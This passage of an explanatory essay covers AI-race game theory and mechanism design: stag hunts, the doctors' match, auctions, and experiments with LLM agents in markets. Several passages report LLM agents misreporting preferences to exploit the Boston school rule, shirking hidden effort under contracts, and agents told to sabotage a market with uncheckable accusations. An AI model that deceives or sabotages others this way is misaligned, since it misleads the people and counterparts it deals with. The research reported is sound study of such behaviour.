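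Lowering prices and improving safety can require opposite policies. In the race with *µ* and *e* at 1 and no information, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the risk of disaster from 80 to 50 percent. Among Cournot's mineral springs, the same cut in the number of sellers doubles the price of water. A merger or a barrier to entry may therefore make the public safer but poorer. A safety rule can also be useful even if a company would profit from it.

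It does justify suspicion, though. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, meaning that companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* compares this to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of generic drugs never enter the market. The Trump administration has criticized the request for an antitrust exemption, according to the Law360 headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

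Amodei replied to an earlier round of these charges in August (Fortune, 2026). He said the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the frontier companies themselves.

Both sides are partly right, because the five proposals would affect competitors differently. The waiting period would mainly hold back whoever has the most capable model and give the others time to catch up, which is the opposite of what a dominant company would normally want. Mandatory tests are more open to the charge, because a large company could bear the expense more easily and the power to block a release could be used against open-weight models, which their developers can't recall.

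Other critics focus on what Anthropic does. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. Amodei concedes a tension, since the Race to the Top works better for the company in front, and being in front speeds up the whole field.

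Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's example leads others to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety practices. If even the best current practices are inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, this is a bad trade. Amodei admits that a company can also lead others to improve from behind, though less strongly, which weakens the case for staying in front. How the effects on racing and safety compare depends on how much slower the field would be without Anthropic, which nobody can observe.

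### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Axios calls the AI companies' position a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company that slows down alone risks losing. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company would still want to race if it knew that all the others were holding back, whereas in a stag hunt it would want to hold back too.

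Suppose two AI developers, Ann and Ben, can each be careful or race. Success is worth 100 to the winner, and the loser gets nothing. If both are careful, there is no disaster and each has an even chance of winning, worth 50. If only Ann races, she is sure to win but may cause a disaster.

- With a 20 percent chance of disaster, racing is worth 80 to her. She races even if Ben is careful, so this is a prisoner's dilemma.
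- With a 60 percent chance, racing is worth only 40. She would rather be careful as long as Ben is, so this is a stag hunt.

If Ben races, Ann does better by racing too in both cases, because some chance of success is better than none. Less hostility makes a stag hunt more likely. For example, if Ben's success were worth 50 to Ann, it would be worth 75 to her if both were careful, and she would race against a careful Ben only if she thought the chance of disaster was below 25 percent.

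Researchers reach very different conclusions about whether racing serves a developer's own interest. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which players race however large the catastrophe would be. Racing makes sense when a rival will go ahead anyway, because holding back wouldn't prevent the catastrophe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the view of the race as a prisoner's dilemma and argues that racing isn't in the racer's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, likewise see self-interest as a possible route to a moratorium. A race can be an equilibrium even when a better equilibrium exists, which helps to explain the disagreement.

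In a stag hunt, companies mainly need assurance that the others will cooperate, and evaluators, public commitments and the incident hotline that the White House has set up with China could provide some. In a prisoner's dilemma, assurance isn't enough, and companies that race have to be penalized. Leaders who disagree about the danger may be playing different games, and one important company that thinks the risk is small can make the others race even if they all think the risk is large. A law with penalties is the safer remedy because it works in either game.

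Even companies that dread an all-out race may be tempted to cut corners. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, with the same settings as before, Ann's expected payoff is 0.50 if both teams are completely safe. If she cut her safety level from 1 to 0.5, her payoff would fall to 0.44, but if she cut it only to 0.82, her payoff would rise to 0.54. Inspectors would therefore have to catch small lapses as well as flagrant ones, and a small lapse in testing or security is much harder to prove than an extra cow on a Swiss mountain.

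An American law also wouldn't bind Chinese developers, who by Amodei's estimate are rarely more than 6 to 12 months behind. He wants to hold talks with China while continuing to limit exports to it, and opposes a general pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows, and wants to pause AI research as soon as possible to negotiate an international deal. If Lifland is right about the time needed, American rules could use up the lead without removing the danger, and the two countries would then face the same choice as Ann and Ben.

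## Setting the rules: the doctors' match and markets of AI agents

Penalties are one way to change what self-interested parties do. Another is to change the rules for how they deal with one another, so that pursuing their own interests leads to a better result. Economists call this mechanism design, and one of its best-known successes is the market in which American hospitals hire new doctors.

### How hospitals came to hire two years early

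American doctors begin their careers with several years of training in a hospital. In the first half of the twentieth century, hospitals competed for the best students by making offers slightly earlier than their rivals. Going first helped a hospital only until the others moved their offers earlier too, and by 1944 students were accepting jobs two years before they graduated. At that stage hospitals had little to judge students on, and many students didn't yet know what kind of medicine they wanted to practise.

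The medical schools ended this race in 1945 by agreeing not to release students' records before a fixed date. Hospitals then began to compete over deadlines. A student with an offer from her second choice wanted to wait for her first, while that hospital wanted an answer before its other candidates took jobs elsewhere. The agreed time for a decision was ten days in 1945, but in 1949 the hospitals' association rejected even twelve hours as too long.

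In the early 1950s, a central match replaced the scramble. Students rank hospitals, hospitals rank students, and a fixed procedure assigns the jobs. The match now fills about 40,000 places a year.

### Deferred acceptance

David Gale and Lloyd Shapley described the procedure in 1962 and called it deferred acceptance. Alvin Roth later showed that by 1962 the doctors' match had been using an equivalent method for a decade.

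Suppose three doctors are looking for jobs at three hospitals, each with one place. These are their true preferences:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | City | Harbor | Valley |
| Ben | Harbor | City | Valley |
| Cleo | City | Harbor | Valley |
| City | Ben | Ann | Cleo |
| Harbor | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
| Valley | Ann | Ben | Cleo |

Doctors apply in order of preference, and a hospital holds on to its best applicant so far without committing itself.

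1. Cleo applies to City, which holds her application.
2. Ann applies to City, which prefers her and turns Cleo down.
3. Cleo applies to Harbor, which holds her application.
4. Ben applies to Harbor, which prefers him and turns Cleo down.
5. Cleo applies to Valley. Nobody is left without a place, so all three hospitals now accept the doctors they are holding.

Ann gets City, Ben gets Harbor and Cleo gets Valley. This match is stable, meaning no doctor and hospital would both rather have each other than what they got. Cleo would prefer City, but City prefers Ann. City would prefer Ben, but Ben prefers Harbor.

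Deferred acceptance always produces a stable match. If a doctor prefers some hospital to the one she got, she must have applied there earlier and been turned down for someone the hospital liked better. A hospital only replaces the applicant it is holding with one it likes better, so it still prefers its final match to her.

If a match isn't stable, some doctors and hospitals have a reason to make private deals beforehand, and the early offers come back. Roth found evidence of this in Britain, where several regions set up their own matches in the 1960s and 1970s. Edinburgh and Cardiff kept their matches, which used stable procedures, while Birmingham and Newcastle gave up their unstable ones after many doctors and hospitals had begun arranging jobs in advance.

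### Who can gain by lying

Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for the doctors, meaning no doctor can gain by misreporting her preferences. A doctor loses nothing by applying to a popular hospital first, because the other hospitals won't commit to anyone while she waits for its answer.

The hospitals have no such guarantee. If City pretends to prefer Cleo to Ann, it turns Ann down, and she applies to Harbor, which drops Ben for her. Ben then applies to City, his second choice, and City gets the doctor it wanted most. But to plan this, City would have to know a lot about everyone else's preferences. Roth proved that no procedure can always give a stable match and be strategy-proof for both sides.

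The match that City gets by lying is also stable under everyone's true preferences. Ann and Ben prefer the honest result, while City and Harbor prefer the match produced by the lie, which would also result if hospitals applied to doctors. Until 1998, the American match used a version that favoured hospitals. Roth and Elliott Peranson estimated that switching to one that favoured doctors would change the job of only about one applicant in a thousand, so the choice mattered less in practice than in this example.

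Stability can also leave applicants worse off. If City really did prefer Cleo to Ann, the only stable match would send Ann to Harbor and Ben to City, though each would rather have the other's job. Swapping them would make the match unstable, because City would rather have Cleo than Ann and Cleo would gladly come. This is a serious drawback where one side's wishes matter more, as in assigning children to schools. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work With LLM Agents?*, cite an estimate that about 5 percent of students in New York's school match could have had a school they ranked higher.

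### Whether the match holds down pay

In 2002, three doctors sued the match's organizers and some hospitals, claiming that the match kept young doctors' pay low. Jeremy Bulow and Jonathan Levin later explained how it could do this. A hospital in the match sets a salary before it knows which doctor it will get.

Suppose Ann is worth $30,000 a year more than Ben to Harbor and $50,000 more to City. Both doctors care only about pay, and either will work for a base salary. If the hospitals could bid for each doctor by name, Ann would earn at least $30,000 above the base, because Harbor would pay up to that much extra to have her instead of Ben.

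Now suppose each hospital has to post one salary for whichever doctor it gets. A high salary is risky because the rival may post a higher one and hire Ann, leaving the hospital to pay its own high salary to Ben. In equilibrium, the hospitals vary their offers unpredictably. Ann earns $18,000 above the base on average and Ben $6,000, so their combined extra pay falls from $30,000 to $24,000. Ann also goes to Harbor 30 percent of the time, though she is worth more to City.

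Muriel Niederle and Roth replied with evidence from the specialist training that some doctors do next. Some specialties use a match and others don't, and they found that pay was about the same in both. A job at a good hospital is also valuable training, and places are limited, so doctors might accept low pay with or without a match.

This is good evidence that abolishing the match wouldn't raise pay by itself. It shows less about what would happen if hospitals bid for each doctor individually, because hospitals outside the match usually don't do that either. Congress exempted the match from antitrust challenges in 2004, and the lawsuit ended without a ruling on whether the match had lowered pay.

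### Payments that make honesty pay

A designer who can use money has more options. In 1961 William Vickrey analysed an auction in which people submit sealed bids and the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Suppose three bidders value a vase at $10, $7 and $4. If they all bid what the vase is worth to them, the first one gets it for $7 and gains $3.

None of them can do better by lying, because a bid affects whether the bidder wins but not the price that bidder pays. If the winner bid $8, she would still pay $7, and if she bid $6, she would lose the vase. The $7 bidder could win only by bidding more than $10, and he would then pay $10 for something worth $7 to him.

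The $7 also equals the harm the winner does to the others, since the vase would otherwise have gone to someone who valued it at $7. The price therefore works like Pigou's toll. In the early 1970s, Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves extended the principle to many other decisions, so that everyone pays for the harm their participation does to others, or receives the value of the benefit.

This protects the auction from a single liar but not from a group. If the $10 and $7 bidders agree that only one of them will bid, the price falls to $4. A dishonest auctioneer can also invent a bid of $9.99 to raise the price.

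The same principle is hard to apply to an ordinary sale. Suppose a buyer values a lamp at $10 and the seller values it at $6, so together they would gain $4 by trading.

- The buyer's participation deprives the seller of a lamp worth $6 to the seller, so the buyer pays $6.
- The seller's participation gives the buyer a lamp worth $10 to the buyer, so the seller receives $10.

Both are honest and the trade goes through, but the scheme takes in $6 and pays out $10. The $4 deficit is as large as the gain from the trade. This is the difficulty behind Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem.

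With more traders, giving up one trade can be enough to avoid a deficit. Suppose two buyers value a lamp at $10 and $8, and two sellers value theirs at $3 and $6. The $8 buyer and the $6 seller don't trade, but their reports set the prices, so the $10 buyer pays $8 and the $3 seller receives $6. Nobody can profit by lying, and the organizer keeps $2. The total gain is $7 instead of the $9 that both trades would have produced.

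### When one repair makes things worse

Designers can rarely fix everything wrong with a market. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed in 1956 that when one condition for efficiency fails and nobody can restore it, meeting the others may make the result worse. They called this the theory of the second best.

Take the mineral springs from Cournot's example, but suppose that each bottle also does 60 cents of harm to people outside the market. The table shows the total surplus after subtracting that harm, with and without a 60-cent charge on each bottle. (The revenue from the charge counts towards the total.)

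| | No charge | 60-cent charge |
|---|---|---|
| One seller | $75 | $60 |
| 100 sellers | −$94 | $80 |

A single seller keeps the price up by selling only 500 bottles, which happens to limit the harm. Competition nearly doubles sales, and the harm then exceeds the combined gains of buyers and sellers. Charging the single seller for the harm cuts sales to 200, which is too few. Either change alone makes things worse, but both together give the best possible total. A designer therefore can't judge a fix without knowing which other failures will remain.

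### Matching rules with LLM agents

Rules sometimes fail because people misunderstand them. In experiments on deferred acceptance, only about half of the participants in some versions reported their preferences honestly, although lying couldn't help them. Hoshino and colleagues tested whether LLM agents do better.

Hoshino and colleagues set up markets in which five agents applied for five places, and all the agents ran on either GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used five sets of preferences, described the market as one for jobs, high schools or nursery schools, and ran each combination 100 times. Everyone knew everyone else's preferences, which makes it easiest to lie successfully. In some markets, the agents negotiated freely for up to 30 rounds. In others, the applicants submitted rankings and a fixed rule assigned the places.

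With deferred acceptance, at least 86 percent of matches were stable in every setting. When the software paired agents at random to negotiate, at most 60 percent were stable. When applicants could choose whom to talk to, the share was mostly below 70 percent, but it reached 99 or 100 percent in three settings. With the preferences used in those three, most of the other rules would also have produced a stable match, so free negotiation seems to work when the problem is easy.

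The agents were also more honest than people. On the two sets of preferences where a comparison was possible, they reported truthfully 95 percent of the time under deferred acceptance, compared with about 55 percent for people. When applicants picked places in a random order, they almost always reported truthfully.

But LLM agents also took advantage of rules that reward lying. Under a rule once used for Boston's schools, each school permanently gives its places to the best applicants in each round, so an applicant who aims too high may find their second choice already full. The agents often misreported their preferences under this rule, and those that did usually got a place they liked at least as much as the one they would have got by telling the truth. A loophole that most people never notice could therefore do more damage in a market of agents.

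Strategy-proof rules, under which agents gain nothing by lying, didn't always make them honest. Under a more complicated one, in which applicants trade their priorities, Gemini agents were honest only about 70 to 90 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 agents lied more when the market was about jobs.

The agents sometimes named the rule and its best strategy in their reasoning, though the instructions mentioned neither. The standard rules were probably in their training data, and the agents might be less honest under an unfamiliar rule. The test also covered only the applicants' choices, and deferred acceptance is strategy-proof only for applicants. Even an honest agent has to know its owner's preferences to report them correctly, and Anthropic's book-trading agents often didn't know them.

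### Contracts and mediators

A designer can also leave a game as it is and give the players a way to bind themselves. Tewolde and colleagues tested two ways to do this, contracts and mediators, in addition to repetition and reputation. For each, every agent proposed a version and the group voted on which to use.

Both can solve the prisoner's dilemma in which Ann and Ben get 1 each if they both cooperate and 0 each if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the other loses 0.5.

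- *A mediator* plays for anyone who asks it to. It cooperates if both players ask and defects if only one does. If Ben uses the mediator, Ann gets 1 by using it too and at most 0 by playing for herself. If Ben defects on his own, she gets 0 with the mediator, which is the best she could do anyway.
- *A contract* makes a lone defector pay the other player 1. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 0.5 instead of 1, and cooperating with a defector earns 0.5 instead of 0. Both players do best by cooperating.

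Without mediators or contracts, the models averaged 7 percent on a scale where 100 percent means that everyone cooperates. The average was 70 percent with mediators and 80 percent with contracts, and both figures rose to about 100 percent in a simulated population where more successful models spread.

Earnings under contracts varied widely around the average, because contracts can move points from one player to another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114 percent, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56 percent and GPT-4o 45 percent. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also reports that LLM agents bargain poorly when their positions are unequal.

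Neither device removes the bad equilibrium. If Ben is going to reject every contract and defect, Ann gains nothing by signing one. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde adds that the ranking applies only to the versions tested. He proposes that designers publish a "mechanism card" for each device, listing what it requires, what it guarantees and how it has failed in tests.

### What contracts leave out

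A contract can only depend on what someone can check. Suppose agents from two firms write a program together. Their contract can require both to contribute code, but if nobody can measure effort, each can contribute mediocre code and leave the hard work to the other.

In *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough*, Huang, Tharas and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding hidden effort to the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. They told some agents to maximize their own payoff and others to maximize the group's. Some groups could also negotiate a contract, which a program then enforced. The table shows how often, on average, five models reached the best joint outcome.

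| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, no contract | 0% | 15% |
| Selfish, enforced contract | 39% | 32% |
| Group-minded, no contract | 99.5% | 100% |
| Group-minded, enforced contract | 99.9% | 98% |

Selfish agents with contracts fell about 60 percentage points short of the best result in the prisoner's dilemma and 68 points short in the stag hunt. Without hidden effort, the shortfall was only 16 points in both games. Most agents cooperated as their contracts required but put in little effort. They lost less than the table suggests, since their payoffs were still 63 and 87 percent of what group-minded agents earned without a contract.

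Huang and colleagues also prove that when a contract can't distinguish situations that call for different actions, no contract among selfish agents achieves the best result on average. The proof assumes that under every available contract, the best outcome isn't an equilibrium in some situations, and the conclusion follows almost immediately. So the theorem is useful mainly as a statement of the problem. It doesn't show how common such situations are, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't hold when contracts cover everything or when large enough payments can depend on the right outcome.

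The near-perfect results of the group-minded agents are not surprising either, because Huang and colleagues judged these agents on the same total payoff they were instructed to pursue. In a mixed group, a single selfish agent can exploit the rest and even cause a collapse. Four of the five models also behaved almost entirely selfishly when they had neither a contract nor instructions about whose payoff to maximize.

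Even when a contract could have covered everything, the agents often wrote bad contracts. In a version of the fishing village, they set catch limits far below what the lake could sustain and renegotiated in only 12 percent of the rounds in which their contract was clearly wasteful.

### Seven rules for a market with cheats

Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, compared more rules in a richer setting. Eighteen DeepSeek-V3 agents each produced one of three goods and bartered with their neighbours for the other two over 200 rounds. Making a unit used 1 point, and receiving a unit of either of the other goods was worth 3. In any trade, either side could take the other's goods without delivering its own. From round 51 on, Ng and Shen added programs that always cheated, until there were 16 of them.

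All the agents could talk, and in seven of the eight markets Ng and Shen added one more rule. The table shows the honest agents' average earnings over the whole run.

| Rule | How it works | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Mediator | Carries out a trade safely if both sides ask it to | 1,556 |
| Changing partners | Agents can drop neighbours and link to others | 1,352 |
| Regulator | Warns, fines and suspends cheats automatically | 1,288 |
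| Talk only | | 1,209 |
| Contracts | An agent that breaks one pays 6 points | 1,130 |
| Reputation | Everyone sees a score for each agent | 1,105 |
| Complaints | A victim pays 1 point to have a cheat fined | 852 |
| Private punishment | An agent spends 1 point to take 3 from another | 685 |

Four of the seven rules did worse than talk alone. Contracts did best in Tewolde and colleagues' games, where one vote settled a single contract for the whole group and payments were automatic. Here, each pair had to propose, review and sign a contract for each deal. Agents let many contracts expire, broke about a fifth of those that came due, and made 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk.

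Ng and Shen then replaced the simple cheats in the mediator's market with LLM agents told to sabotage it. The most effective saboteurs lowered the honest agents' earnings by 13 percent. They cited real trades and added accusations that nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for someone else. But the least sophisticated saboteurs raised earnings by 14 percent. Ng and Shen think they did this by accidentally creating extra trade. But the researchers ran each version only once, so the increase may also have been chance, as may the smaller differences in the table.

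The mediator also had advantages that a real one would lack. It charged nothing, never made a mistake and couldn't take a bribe.

### How separate agent markets should be

Automated trading can go wrong faster than people can react. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and many researchers think trading programs made the fall much worse. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask how to keep a similar crash among AI agents from spreading to the rest of the economy.

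They classify agent markets by whether they arise by design or by accident, and by how permeable their boundary with the human economy is. They expect that by default a large, permeable agent economy will grow up by accident. A completely sealed one would be safe but useless, since agents have to buy and sell real things for their owners. As a compromise, agents could trade in their own currency, with limits and human oversight where people exchange it for ordinary money. But no single company or government can decide how permeable the boundary is. A firm that lets its agents trade freely gains business from more cautious firms, so keeping the two economies separate is itself a mixed-motive problem.

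A separate currency could also make the market fairer. Tomašev and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined shipwreck survivors bidding for everything on their island with equal numbers of clamshells. In an agent market, each person would get the same budget of credits, which their agents would use to bid for shared resources such as computing time or access to data.

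The result should pass what Dworkin called the envy test, meaning that nobody prefers another person's purchases to their own. Suppose Ann spends her 100 credits on computing time and Ben spends his 100 on data. If Ann preferred Ben's data, she could have bought it instead, because it also cost 100 credits. This argument is the first step in the proof of the first welfare theorem, applied to people with equal budgets. As in the second welfare theorem, the scheme changes what people start with and leaves the rest to trade.

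Tomašev and colleagues raise several objections themselves. A more capable agent may bid more cleverly or do more with the same resources. Ann might then envy Ben's agent even if she doesn't envy his computing time, and the envy test would miss this. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one. And equal budgets would mean little if rich people could buy more credits.

### Order without a designer

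Mark Miller and Eric Drexler put more trust in trade itself. In *Markets and Computation* (1988), they proposed organizing large computer systems as markets in which programs buy and sell resources such as processor time and storage. They argued, as Hayek did about tin, that trade and prices can combine local decisions into "globally effective behavior".

The experiments with agents give this view some support. In Ng and Shen's market, agents that could only talk did better than agents under four of the seven formal rules. But Miller and Drexler's markets also need rules. Somebody has to write the software that protects property and enforces payment, because a program can't sell its storage if others can take it for free. Miller and Drexler disagree with Tomašev and colleagues about how much to decide in advance beyond that. The history of the doctors' match is evidence against deciding very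 little, because hospitals and students had decades to find a good arrangement by themselves, and instead hospitals made offers earlier and earlier.

But a designer may not want what the participants want. Suppose the vase is for sale on a platform that keeps part of the price. If the platform sets a minimum of $9, the winner pays $9 instead of $7. But if the highest bidder had valued the vase at only $8, it would have gone unsold and an $8 gain would have been lost. The auction is strategy-proof with or without the minimum, so we can't tell whose interests its rules serve from the fact that bidders are honest. Similarly, the doctors' match favoured hospitals for more than 40 years while producing stable results.

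One answer is to let participants choose the rules, as the villagers of Törbel did. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues for this on practical grounds, since people resist or get around arrangements they think are illegitimate, and the arrangements then stop working. But participants may still vote for rules that hurt outsiders, as sellers probably would if they voted on a minimum price.

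### What a designer can do with partial control

Someone who runs a platform usually controls only its rules. They can decide who moves first, what the agents see, which payments to require and whether to offer a mediator. They can't count on the agents' goodwill, so they should prefer rules that reward honesty and are easy to follow. They also have to test the rules with the agents that will use them, since contracts and reputation scores did much worse in some experiments than theory suggests. And they need to ask who is missing from the market, because a mediator that stops Ann and Ben from undercutting each other is bad for their customers.

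A developer or owner who controls only one agent can't change the rules, and making that agent faithful to its owner isn't enough to produce a good result. Trivedi and colleagues imagine booking agents that reserve restaurant tables their owners may not use, while the restaurants' agents overbook in response. Every agent does its job, yet people go hungry outside restaurants with empty tables. Making one agent generous may only invite others to exploit it. The agent can instead cooperate on condition that others do, make commitments that others can verify, and stay out of markets where it would have to cheat to compete. Where the rules are strategy-proof, it can tell the truth without putting itself at a disadvantage.

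A company that trains all the agents in a market could make them care about one another, so that they would put in effort even where it is hidden and contracts can't enforce it. But the outcome would then depend heavily on whose interests the agents counted. Huang and colleagues' group-minded fishers maximized the group's total catch, and nobody outside the group was affected. If Ann's and Ben's agents maximized the two sellers' total profit from their mineral springs and ignored the buyers, they would charge the monopoly price.
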